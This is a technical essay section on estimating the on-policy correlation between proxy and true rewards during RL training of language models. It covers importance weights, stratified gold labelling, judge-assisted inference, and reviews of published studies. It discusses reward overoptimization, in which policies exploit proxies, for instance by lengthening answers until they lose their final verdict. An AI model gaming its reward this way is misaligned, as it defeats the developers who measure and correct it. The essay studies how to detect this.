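Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, argue that variance is too pessimistic a criterion when a few weights are very large. They prove that roughly exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient, where KL is the divergence of the target policy from the policy that generated the samples. If the log weight typically varies by s around its mean under the target policy, exp(KL + O(s)) samples are enough for any function of moderate size, but with only exp(KL − O(s)) samples the estimate fails for some functions.

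The theorem is most informative when s is small compared with the KL divergence. In the three-answer example, the KL divergence is 1.5 nats, which suggests about five samples. But s is 2.1 nats, and five base-policy outputs would rarely include a C. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition that covers the range between the two bounds.

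The table compares the two criteria when the log weights follow a normal distribution, in which case 1 + χ² equals exp(2 · KL).

| KL divergence (nats) | Samples needed, exp(KL) | Effective size of 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 819 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 368 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 135 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 |
| 10 | 22,000 | below 1 |
| 20 | 485 million | below 1 |

Even under the more lenient criterion, base-policy labels can't be reused after long training. Language models easily diverge too far for reuse because the log ratios of an answer's tokens add up. A shift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Between neighbouring checkpoints, the divergence can be a fraction of a nat, in which case most of the old labels remain useful.

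Developers usually estimate the effective sample size from the weights, as (Σw)²/Σw². This estimate can be far too high when the sample contains no outputs with large weights. For example, if a sample of 100 base-policy outputs has no C, its weights are all moderate, and the formula gives about 70 when the real value is 5. A version based on KL divergence, from *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016), gives 80.

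The average weight is a better warning. It should be close to 1, but in the sample without a C it is 0.56, because 45% of the current policy's probability lies on an answer that the sample lacks. Chatterjee and Diaconis use the same quantity to prove their lower bound, showing that with far fewer than exp(KL) samples, the average weight usually falls well below 1. It requires no gold labels, so a developer can compute it on a large set of unlabelled base-policy outputs before deciding whether reuse is worthwhile. The check requires exact probabilities at the temperature that generated the outputs, so it can't be used for a tilted policy whose normalizing constant is unknown.

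Adding a few fresh labels to the old ones helps more than the sum of the two effective sample sizes suggests. Suppose the developer adds 100 labels on the optimized policy's outputs to the 1,000 from the base policy, and treats all 1,100 as one sample from a 10:1 mixture of the base and optimized policies. Each output's weight is then its probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the mixture. This weight is at most 11. The combined sample is worth about 245 fresh labels, compared with 148 if the effective sizes of the two sets are computed separately and added. The old labels include plenty of As and Bs but few Cs, which the new labels supply.

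### Retraining a reward model with the same weights

Importance weights can also be used to retrain the proxy. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) retrain the reward model during a run on the original preference pairs, weighting each pair by how much more likely the current policy is to write its two answers than the policy that generated them. This aims to give the reward model that best fits the current policy's outputs, without new labels. They prove that its error approaches the minimum as the number of pairs grows, but their error bound is proportional to the largest weight. In the three-answer example, a pair of Cs has a weight of 45², or about 2,000.

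In their language-model experiments, a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled about 278,000 pairs. They retrained the proxy after every 100,000 training samples and made the latest policy the new reference policy for the KL penalty. The table gives the percentage of answers that the gold reward model preferred to a reference answer.

| Model and task | Standard training | Retrained once | Retrained twice |
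|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

Most of these figures come from a single run. The gains are substantial, but the importance weights may have had little to do with them. To limit the variance, Ackermann and colleagues divided by a mixture of the two policies' probabilities and raised the result to the power 0.001. With those settings no pair can get a weight above 1.0023, and a pair that has become 10²⁰ times less likely still gets a weight of about 0.96. The retrained reward model therefore learned from nearly the same objective as the first one. (They describe the exponent as close to taking the geometric mean of the token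 ratios, but for answers of 106 tokens that would be an exponent of about 0.009.)

Their own ablation points to another cause, which is moving the reference for the KL penalty. In one set of runs with Pythia 1B, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. They also tried exponents up to 0.03, which leave much more of the weighting in place, and found no consistent trend. They did not report a run with a reward model retrained on equal weights, which would have isolated the effect of the weighting. In a two-dimensional toy task, they used the raw weights, and the retrained reward model did become more accurate near the current policy.

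### Choosing outputs by proxy score

Random labelling ignores the proxy scores, which are available for every output before anyone labels it. For the covariance, this information is valuable because

Cov_π(P, T) = E_π[ (P − μ) · m(P) ]

where μ is the mean proxy reward and m(p) is the average true reward of outputs with proxy score p. A developer can score many thousands of outputs to learn μ and the distribution of P almost exactly. Gold labels then only have to determine m.

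The procedure is to sort the scored outputs into groups h with similar scores p_h. Each group makes up a share W_h of the outputs. The developer labels n_h outputs chosen at random within each group and computes their average true reward T̄_h. The estimate is

Σ W_h · (p_h − μ) · T̄_h

and its variance is Σ W_h² · (p_h − μ)² · s_h² / n_h, where s_h is the standard deviation of the gold labels within the group. For a fixed total number of labels n, the variance is smallest when

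n_h is proportional to W_h · |p_h − μ| · s_h

The best scores to label are therefore common, far from the mean and hard to predict. Chatterjee and Diaconis mention the classical version of this rule, which is to sample each point in proportion to the size of its contribution to the average.

The shares W_h keep the estimate unbiased by weighting each group by its real frequency. If the developer instead picks outputs one at a time, each with some probability e, dividing that output's term by e makes the equivalent correction. Every score that contributes to the covariance must have some chance of being selected.

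In the three-answer example, each answer has a fixed true reward, so three labels would give the covariance exactly. Suppose instead that each gold label has noise with a standard deviation of 1. For the tilted policy of strength 1, the rule assigns 50% of the labels to answer A, 43% to C and 7% to B, although B makes up two-thirds of the outputs. B barely affects the covariance because its proxy reward of 1 is close to the mean of 0.95. Detecting the negative covariance with 80% power takes about 60 labels assigned this way, compared with about 360 labels on random outputs.

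Most proxies will give smaller savings. If the two rewards are jointly normal and nearly uncorrelated, the variance falls to 2/π of its value under random labelling. Telling a correlation of 0.1 from zero then takes about 500 labels instead of 783.

Choosing by score also helps find rare exploits. A random sample of 100 base-policy outputs often misses C, but 1,000 scored outputs almost certainly include it, and its proxy reward of 3 makes it easy to find. The rule of three still applies, but to the number of outputs scored rather than labelled.

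If the developer labels only the outputs with the highest and lowest proxy scores, a straight line through the two ends gives the slope only when the relation is linear. Otherwise the result can be badly wrong. In the three-answer example, the line from A to C always slopes downwards, even under the base policy, where the covariance is positive. Labels at the extremes also give little information about outputs with ordinary proxy scores. An exploit that scores near the average hardly affects the covariance, but it can lower the mean true reward. Converting the covariance into a correlation also requires the spread of true reward, so the developer must label enough outputs in the middle to estimate it.

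With many proxy-scored answers per prompt, one gold label per prompt is enough to estimate the average within-prompt covariance. The developer subtracts the average proxy score of the prompt's other answers from that of the labelled answer, multiplies the difference by the gold label, and averages the products across prompts. Differences in true reward between prompts add noise, because there is no second label to cancel them. If these differences account for a share b_T of the variance in true reward, distinguishing a within-prompt correlation of 0.1 from zero takes about 783/(1 − b_T) labels. Landesberg found a share of 30% on mathematics problems, which gives 1,120 labels, fewer than the 1,560 needed with two labels per prompt. In the Chatbot Arena data the share is 81%, which gives more than 4,000.

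### Adding a cheap judge

A language model can judge every output at a small fraction of the cost of a gold label, but its verdicts may be biased. *Prediction-powered inference*, which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced, uses gold labels to remove the bias. Suppose the judge scores n labelled outputs and a much larger number N of unlabelled ones, all from the current policy. Writing J for the judge's score, the estimate of the mean true reward is

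λ · (average J on the unlabelled outputs) + average of (T − λ · J) on the labelled outputs

*PPI++* (2023) adds the tunable weight λ. For any fixed λ, the two terms involving J cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor. The best λ is Cov(T, J) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(J)), which is near zero for a noisy judge, so the estimate then uses almost only the gold labels.

With the best λ, the variance is

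(Var(T)/n) · ( 1 − ρ² · N/(n + N) )

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the gold labels. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive the resulting rule of thumb: when N is large, the judge saves a share ρ² of the labels. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half, and a correlation of 0.3 saves 9%.

The sign of ρ doesn't matter, so even a proxy that training has exploited can serve as the judge. Under the optimized policy in the three-answer example, the proxy's correlation with the true reward is −0.85. By this formula, using the proxy as the judge makes 100 gold labels as informative about the mean true reward as 350 would be without it. At the peak, the correlation is zero, so the proxy wouldn't reduce the number of gold labels needed, even though its score still completely determines the true reward in this example. Chen and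 colleagues note that it's best to replace a judge's score with the average gold label at that score, estimated as a curve if the relation isn't linear.

All of this depends on how well the judge scores the current policy's outputs. A judge might correctly score A as 0 and B as 1 but wrongly score C as 1.

| Policy | Share of labels the judge saves | Bad answers that the judge approves |
|---|---|---|
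| Base | 85% | 2% |
| Tilted, strength 1 | 23% | 29% |
| Optimized | 0% | 82% |

A developer can't reuse the correction from the base policy, either. The judge's average score is only 0.02 too high there, and subtracting 0.02 under the optimized policy would give a mean true reward of 0.88, when the true value is 0. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into the estimate and lets them vary between regions of the output space, but those rates also need fresh gold labels as the policy changes.

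*No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that the same fresh labels must then be used to estimate both the mean and the quality of the judge. If the scores are jointly normal and N is very large, estimating λ from n labels lowers the variance only when ρ² is greater than 1/(n − 2). With 27 labels, a judge with a correlation below 0.2 makes the estimate worse.

For a comparison of two checkpoints, the relevant correlation is between the proxy's score differences and the gold score differences. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares translation systems on the same inputs and shows that the share of labels saved is the square of the correlation between the human and automatic score differences. This correlation can be much higher or lower than the correlation on either system alone. On six datasets from the annual WMT translation competitions, giving both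 systems the same inputs was generally more efficient than giving them different ones. If a judge's score differences correlated at 0.6 with the gold differences, the 12,500 labels needed to compare means after a small training step would fall to 8,000.

### From a mean to a correlation

A correlation isn't an average over outputs, but it behaves like one in large samples. Its *influence function* measures how much the correlation changes, per unit of added weight, when one output gets slightly more weight. *Influence Function and Robust Variant of Kernel Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2017) gives the general definition, with covariance as an example. For standardized rewards p and t with correlation r, the influence function is

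ψ = p · t − r · (p² + t²)/2

The error of a sample correlation is approximately the average of ψ over the sample. Prediction-powered inference therefore works as before, with ψ in place of the true reward. In practice, the developer computes three correlations:

estimate = r(P, T) on labelled outputs + λ · ( r(P, J) on unlabelled outputs − r(P, J) on labelled outputs )

*A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) uses resampling to get confidence intervals and lists correlation coefficients among its applications. Rank measures also have influence functions. For Kendall's tau, *Semi-Supervised U-statistics* (2024) found that tests using unlabelled data had substantially more power than the classical test, though one variant gave too many false positives in small samples. *A Unified Framework for Semiparametrically Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes a class of problems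 in which no method can do better than using the labelled data alone.

The share of labels saved is R², where R is the correlation between the influence values computed with gold labels and those computed with the judge's scores. If the proxy is independent of both the true reward and the judge's score, R equals the correlation between the judge's scores and the gold labels. In that case, a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the gold labels would reduce the number of labels needed to detect a proxy correlation of about 0.1 from 783 to roughly 400. Using the judge and also optimally choosing which outputs to label based on their proxy scores would reduce it to about 250.

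A judge that shares the proxy's errors is less useful for estimating the correlation between proxy and true reward. Suppose all the scores are jointly normal and the judge's score is related to the true reward only through the proxy score. If the judge's correlation with the gold labels is a, using the judge reduces the number of gold labels needed by a fraction a² when estimating a mean, but only a²/4 when estimating the correlation. For example, if the proxy has a correlation of 0.5 with the true reward and 0.9 with the judge, a is 0.45, so the judge saves about 20% of the labels for the mean and 5% for the correlation. A judge built differently from the reward model may therefore be a better choice than one that agrees slightly more with the gold labels.

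### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of gold labels. Their main theorem makes several assumptions:

- The gold label and the judge's verdict are both pass or fail.
- The goal is an unbiased estimate of the model's mean score.
- The labelled outputs are a random sample, and the estimate uses only the scores and not the prompts.
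- The judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers pass.

Under these conditions ρ² is at most 0.5, and no unbiased estimate can do better than prediction-powered inference. The last condition is strict. If 90% of a model's answers pass, the theorem covers only judges that agree with the gold labels at most 90% of the time, which is the rate a judge would reach by approving everything. A judge within that limit can still be useful. For example, one that rejects all the bad answers and an equal number of good ones has 90% agreement and a ρ² of 0.44, which makes each gold label worth 1.8 labels used without the judge.

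Swapping pass and fail leaves ρ² unchanged, so the limit also applies to models that usually fail. In the earlier example, a quarter of the patches deserve merging, and the test results match the maintainers' decisions on 75% of all patches, the same rate as rejecting every patch. Using the tests as the judge saves a third of the labels.

Dorner and colleagues show that high agreement alone does not guarantee a saving, which can be zero at any agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100%. If the judge is more accurate than the model but still makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε no greater than 1, the limit on the saving rises to a factor of 2/ε. They prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference, not for every unbiased method.

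In the paper's experiments with models from 2024, pass/fail judges reduced the number of gold labels needed by less than a factor of two on the question-answering benchmark MMLU, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, GPT-4 as judge came close to a factor of two for some models. When Claude judged GPT-4 on each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, it exceeded a factor of two in only six. In some tasks judging is easier than answering, and the theorem allows larger savings there.

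The limit does not apply when estimating correlations, because the theorem bounds the correlation between judge and gold scores, not between their influence values. Suppose 80% of outputs are good at every proxy score. The proxy gives 60% of outputs a score of 0 and the rest −1 or 1 equally often. The judge is wrong on 20% of outputs, half of them good and half bad, and all of these have a proxy score of 0. This judge meets the theorem's conditions and saves only 14% of the gold labels when estimating the mean. But outputs with a proxy score of 0, which is the average, contribute nothing to the covariance, so with enough unlabelled outputs the judge could replace nearly all the gold labels when estimating the correlation.

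The factor of two does hold for prediction-powered estimates of a correlation when the proxy score is independent of both the gold label and the judge's verdict. If the judge errs mainly on the outputs with the highest proxy scores, as a judge fooled by an exploit would, using it can save even fewer gold labels when estimating the correlation than when estimating the mean.

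## What has been measured on language models during training

Most published studies either track the mean true reward or measure agreement between the proxy and true rewards once, on a fixed set of outputs. Both take less work than labeling a sample of outputs at every checkpoint and reporting the within-prompt correlation with a confidence interval, which researchers could do in principle. Two studies from 2026 label every training output automatically, so they could compute the on-policy correlation with almost no extra work, but they mostly use the labels for other statistics.

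### Human judgements of whole policies

In an early measurement with human labels, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies, each with a different KL penalty, against an earlier version of their reward model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. As optimization grew stronger, the labellers' preference fell further below what the reward model predicted, until the reward model became "anti-correlated with human preferences".

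Each data point in this comparison is a policy, so the anti-correlation means that policies with a higher predicted preference tended to have a lower actual one. The result also suggests something about individual outputs. Progressively weakening the penalty roughly follows the tilted path, where a falling true reward implies a negative average within-prompt covariance between proxy and true reward. The experiment does not measure the size of this within-prompt correlation, or show whether the reward model misjudged most summaries slightly or a few badly.

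### What a curve of mean rewards implies

Gao and colleagues plotted the mean gold reward against d = √KL. For best-of-n selection, they fitted the curve

R(d) = d · (a − c · d)

where a and c are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000.

The covariance identity turns this curve into a statement about correlation. Suppose that best-of-n selection is close to tilting, and that the proxy scores for each prompt are normal with standard deviation σ. A tilt of strength s then has a KL divergence of s²σ²/2, so d = sσ/√2. The mean gold reward rises by Cov(P, T) per unit of s, which is √2 · ρ · sd(T) per unit of d. Setting this equal to the slope of the fitted curve gives

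ρ · sd(T) = (a − 2 · c · d) / √2

If the spread of the gold reward stays constant, the correlation falls linearly as d grows. It reaches zero at d = a/(2c), where the gold reward peaks. Selection becomes worse than the base policy beyond d = a/c, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve d · (a − c · log d). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, which would require a correlation above 1, and they note that the formula probably doesn't hold near that point. Their reinforcement learning runs also reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same increase in proxy reward, so the conversion above doesn't apply to those runs.

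Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs leaving the reward model's training distribution, where the relation between proxy and gold scores weakens. This is a claim about the on-policy correlation, but their evidence is the curve of mean scores. Later work has also mostly reported means. The scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, which fits their results with an R² of 97% to 99%, describes average performance. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* gives each checkpoint a rating and warns that a divergence between proxy and gold ratings does not identify a mechanism or show that people would judge quality to have declined.

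### Agreement on pairs from a single policy

A result in the appendix of Stiennon and colleagues is closer to an on-policy correlation. They took pairs of summaries written by the same policy at the same temperature and measured how often various judges agreed with a labeller about which was better, using the 6.7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives agreement with a single labeller in percent, with standard errors. ROUGE is an automatic score based on word overlap with a human-written summary.

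| Judge | Pairs from the base policy | Pairs from the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 69.7 ± 1.1 | 62.3 ± 2.1 |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 57.4 ± 2.0 |
| ROUGE | 56.9 ± 0.6 | 49.9 ± 2.1 |
| Another labeller | 70.8 ± 2.6 | 60.4 ± 5.9 |

The standard errors in the first row correspond to roughly 1,750 and 530 labelled pairs. The trained policy was 14 nats from the base policy, a distance at which the base-policy theorems would require an almost perfect proxy. The larger reward model's agreement with labellers was still about six standard errors above chance.

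The fall from 69.7% to 62.3% is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. But labellers also agreed less with each other on the trained policy's summaries. If we correct for this with the formulas for noisy pairwise labels, the reward model's accuracy falls only from about 81% to 77%. The 77% could easily be off by eight points, because the agreement between labellers is so uncertain. The smaller reward model and ROUGE lost 10 and 7 points, although training did not optimize either. This suggests that the trained policy's summaries were harder to tell apart, and that the data can't show how much the reward model itself deteriorated.

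### One agreement figure for a whole run

Most studies don't repeat the measurement after training. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a small Qwen model against three proxies and used a separate reward model as the gold reward. They measured how often each proxy preferred the same response as the gold reward model in 5,000 held-out pairs.

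| Proxy | Agreement with the gold reward model |
|---|---|
| 184-million-parameter reward model | 73.6% |
| The same model, fine-tuned on 20,000 gold-labelled pairs | 85.7% |
| 435-million-parameter reward model | 95.2% |

The middle proxy's figure of 85.7%, measured on 5,000 pairs, has a standard error of about half a percentage point and corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.90 if the rewards are jointly normal. But Wang and colleagues computed only one figure for each proxy and did not update it as the policy changed. When the policy was trained against the middle proxy, the mean gold reward, averaged over five runs, peaked at a KL divergence of about 27 nats with PPO and 39 nats with GRPO. At a peak, the within-prompt covariances, weighted as the algorithm weights them, should average roughly zero. Nobody could tell from the 85.7% alone that the proxy had stopped being useful there.

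The three figures predicted how serious the problem would be. Overoptimization was strongest with the 73.6% proxy, and with the 95.2% proxy even the simplest training methods did almost as well as the more cautious ones. Agreement on fixed pairs can therefore help developers choose between proxies, which is also how *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* used it, but it can't show when to stop training. Razin and colleagues explain that during training the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs, so its accuracy on other outputs may be misleading.

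*EvidenceRL* (2026) checked its proxy on the outputs of trained models in a medical diagnosis task. The proxy accepted a diagnosis if its text embedding was similar enough to that of the reference diagnosis, and a separate judge then decided whether the two matched. When the proxy accepted a diagnosis, the judge agreed 98.0% of the time for trained models (24,896 pairs) and 97.2% of the time for untrained ones (38,629 pairs). The 145 wrongly accepted diagnoses were near misses, such as a heart condition that overlapped with the correct one.

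This is good evidence that the policy did not learn to exploit the similarity score, since an exploit would have produced many wrongly accepted diagnoses. It is weaker evidence of how well the proxy ranks outputs. The 145 errors imply that the proxy accepted only about 7,000 of the 24,896 pairs, and precision does not count the correct diagnoses among the pairs it rejected. Precision also rises when more of a model's answers are correct, even if the proxy is no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

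### A rolling correlation near zero

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) report an on-policy correlation between proxy and true reward. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on yes/no legal questions with a deliberately superficial proxy, a weighted sum of the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer. The true reward, based on an answer key, was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 if the model gave no answer in the required format. They recorded both rewards for about 15,000 training outputs.

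Over the second half of training, the mean proxy reward was 1.02 and the mean true reward was 0.03. The correlation between the two rewards, over a moving window of 128 outputs, was −0.020 at the end of training.

That window covers four training steps, with eight answers to each of 16 prompts, so the coefficient is a pooled correlation over nearly current outputs. It is also imprecise. Fisher's formula gives an interval from −0.19 to 0.15, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. The recorded data from the second half of training contain about 950 groups of eight answers, enough to estimate an average within-prompt correlation with a standard error of about 0.01.

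The rolling correlation between the proxy and correctness stayed near zero for the whole run. The proxy would therefore probably fail Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a correlated proxy, which requires a positive correlation under the base policy. The run shows what happens when training optimizes an irrelevant score, rather than a good proxy ceasing to track correctness.

The near-zero correlation also does not reflect the most serious damage. On 320 held-out questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, because the share of outputs with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. The proxy rewarded length, and the outputs grew until they reached the limit of 256 tokens, which often left no room for the final "yes" or "no". The mean true reward fell only from 0.10 to 0.03, because the base model had been wrong almost as often as it was right, and losing both right and wrong answers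 barely changed the average.

If the true reward had been 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, it would have fallen by 0.43. To the extent that GRPO follows the tilted path, this reward's on-policy covariance with the proxy must then have been negative for part of the run. A correlation can only reveal harms that the true reward penalizes, and the true reward used here treated a missing answer as neutral.

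### Why batch averages are not enough

Sahoo and Shenk also report a "regret gap", which is the rise in the proxy reward minus a constant times the rise in the true reward, with both rewards smoothed by averaging over time. The constant comes from how the two averages moved together in the first tenth of training. By the end of the run, the gap had reached 1.10.

A correlation between such averages is not an on-policy correlation. While the policy is changing, it mostly reflects whether both rewards have trended in the same direction, as a correlation across checkpoints does. But it would be misleading even for a policy that had stopped changing, because averaging over a batch cancels most of the differences between answers to the same prompt and keeps more of the differences between prompts. For batches of N random prompts with k answers each, the covariance of the two batch averages is

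(between-prompt covariance) / N + (within-prompt covariance) / (N · k)

Only the within-prompt part affects training, but its weight relative to the between-prompt part is 1/k of what it is in the pooled covariance.

The earlier example with easy and hard prompts shows how large the distortion can be. The proxy in that example carried no information about which answer to a prompt was better, yet the pooled correlation was 0.8. With eight answers per prompt, the correlation between batch averages is 0.97. If the proxy instead ranked every pair of answers to the same prompt in the wrong order, that correlation would still be 0.94, even though training on the proxy would make the policy worse.

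### Calibration on the policy's own answers

The most detailed record of a proxy during training is in Agnihotri and Kapoor's *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026). They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems for 100 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight answers to each. The proxy was a 27-billion-parameter judge's estimate of the probability that the final answer was correct. The judge never saw the answer key. The training program used the key to label all 25,600 answers, but the labels did not affect training. In a second run, a comparison judge built on the same underlying model supplied the reward.

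The main statistic is *calibration*. A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of success. For example, 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 should be correct. To measure the calibration error, the answers were sorted into ten bins by score, and the differences between each bin's mean score and its share of correct answers were averaged. The error was 0.074 for the main judge and 0.141 for the comparison judge.

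Calibration and correlation can differ completely. Suppose 70% of answers are correct:

- A judge that gives every answer a score of 0.7 has no calibration error, but its scores carry no information about which answers are correct.
- A judge that gives correct answers 0.9 and wrong ones 0.8 has a correlation of 1 and a calibration error of 0.31.

Shifting or rescaling the scores changes their calibration but not their correlation. Still, perfect calibration on the current policy's outputs would be a strong property. It means that the average true reward of answers with score P is exactly P, and therefore

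Cov(P, T) = Var(P)

The slope of true reward against proxy reward is then 1, and the correlation is sd(P)/sd(T), which can't be negative.

The weakness of this result is that it holds for outputs pooled across problems. A judge would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer to a problem the same score, equal to the share of the policy's answers to that problem that are correct. It could also have a high pooled correlation, but the policy would learn nothing from its scores.

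Agnihotri and Kapoor don't report a correlation, but their other figures put a lower limit on it. The mean squared difference between score and correctness (the *Brier score*) was 0.077. This can't be smaller than the mean squared error of the best straight-line prediction of correctness from the score, which is (1 − ρ²) · Var(T), where ρ is the pooled correlation and T is correctness. If 70% of the answers were correct, Var(T) is 0.21 and ρ is at least 0.80. The same calculation gives at least 0.70 for the comparison judge, whose Brier score was 0.106.

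The judge's scores tracked correctness less well within prompts than across the whole run. Across the run, a random correct answer outscored a random wrong one 95.6% of the time. If the same rate held within each group of eight answers, and the scores were roughly normal, a group's only correct answer would score highest about 82% of the time. It did so 59% of the time, which corresponds to ranking about 87% of the pairs in those groups correctly. Groups with only one correct answer come from hard problems, so agreement was probably better in other groups. Still, part of the 95.6% must come from the judge giving higher scores to answers on easier problems.

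Agnihotri and Kapoor also tracked the judge's mean score minus the share of correct answers. This gap stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 for all 100 steps, so the judge slightly underrated the policy. The stable gap is reassuring because a policy learning to exploit the judge would raise its mean score faster than its accuracy. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the judge as the reward, compared with 76.9% with the answer key and 72.8% with random rewards.

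This was a fairly easy test, however, because it was a single short run and the judge was about 15 times the size of the policy. The judge did less well in a second run, on the 1,758 problems that the base model mostly failed. It gave answers a mean probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. A threshold of 0.5 would have accepted 65% of the correct answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones. These rates imply a pooled correlation of about 0.53 between the judge's verdict and correctness. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted did not grow during training, so the overconfidence came from the harder problems and not from the policy exploiting the judge.

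Code may be harder to judge. On a fixed set of other models' answers to short programming tasks, 74% of the programs that the judge scored above 0.9 were correct, compared with 87% of such answers in mathematics. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model reading code without running it can't see the edge cases that hidden tests check. Hidden tests could label every output of a coding run, as the answer key did here.

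### Where the evidence agrees and what is missing

In all the studies that optimize hard against a learned reward model, the mean true reward eventually peaks and then declines, but the KL divergence at which it peaks varies widely. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the peak came at 27 to 45 nats, depending on the training method. Gao and colleagues found that its location changed with the size of the proxy but hardly at all with the size of the policy. A fixed KL threshold therefore cannot replace a measurement on the policy being trained.

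The studies had different results on whether a proxy's agreement with the true reward declines during training, which is unsurprising given how different their proxies were. The table compares what each study measured.

| Measurement | Trained policy's own outputs | Within prompts | Points during training | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, pairwise agreement | Yes | Yes | Before and after | Yes |
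| Wang and colleagues, pairwise agreement | No | Yes | One figure per proxy | No |
| Sahoo and Shenk, rolling correlation | Yes | No | Throughout | No |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor, calibration error | Yes | No | Whole run combined | No |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor, ranking within groups | Yes | Yes | Whole run combined | No |

None of these studies reports within-prompt correlations, with uncertainty intervals, for the current policy's outputs at several checkpoints. Laidlaw and colleagues' scatter plots show the outputs of trained policies, but only at the end of training and without separating the outputs by prompt.

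Ye and Benton define the missing coefficient as the Pearson correlation between the two rewards after subtracting each prompt's average from both, computed within each prompt and then averaged over prompts. They also list the correlation of raw rewards, but warn that it can be biased if a reward model systematically favours certain groups of prompts. They estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap that resamples both prompts and answers, and find that a clean measurement takes on the order of 1,000 samples. This is consistent with the earlier figure of about 1,040 labels to distinguish a within-prompt correlation of 0.1 from zero with four answers per prompt. They add that developers can estimate a related quantity at every step of training.

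Runs with an answer key already have the labels needed to compute the within-prompt correlation between proxy and true reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor's main run produced 2,560 labelled answers every ten steps, in groups of eight. In 57% of the groups over the whole run, all eight answers were correct or all were wrong, so those groups add nothing to the covariance. Each block of ten steps should still give a correlation with a standard error of about 0.02 to 0.03. Agnihotri and Kapoor plan to release every answer and its reward, so other researchers could compute the correlation for each of the ten blocks.
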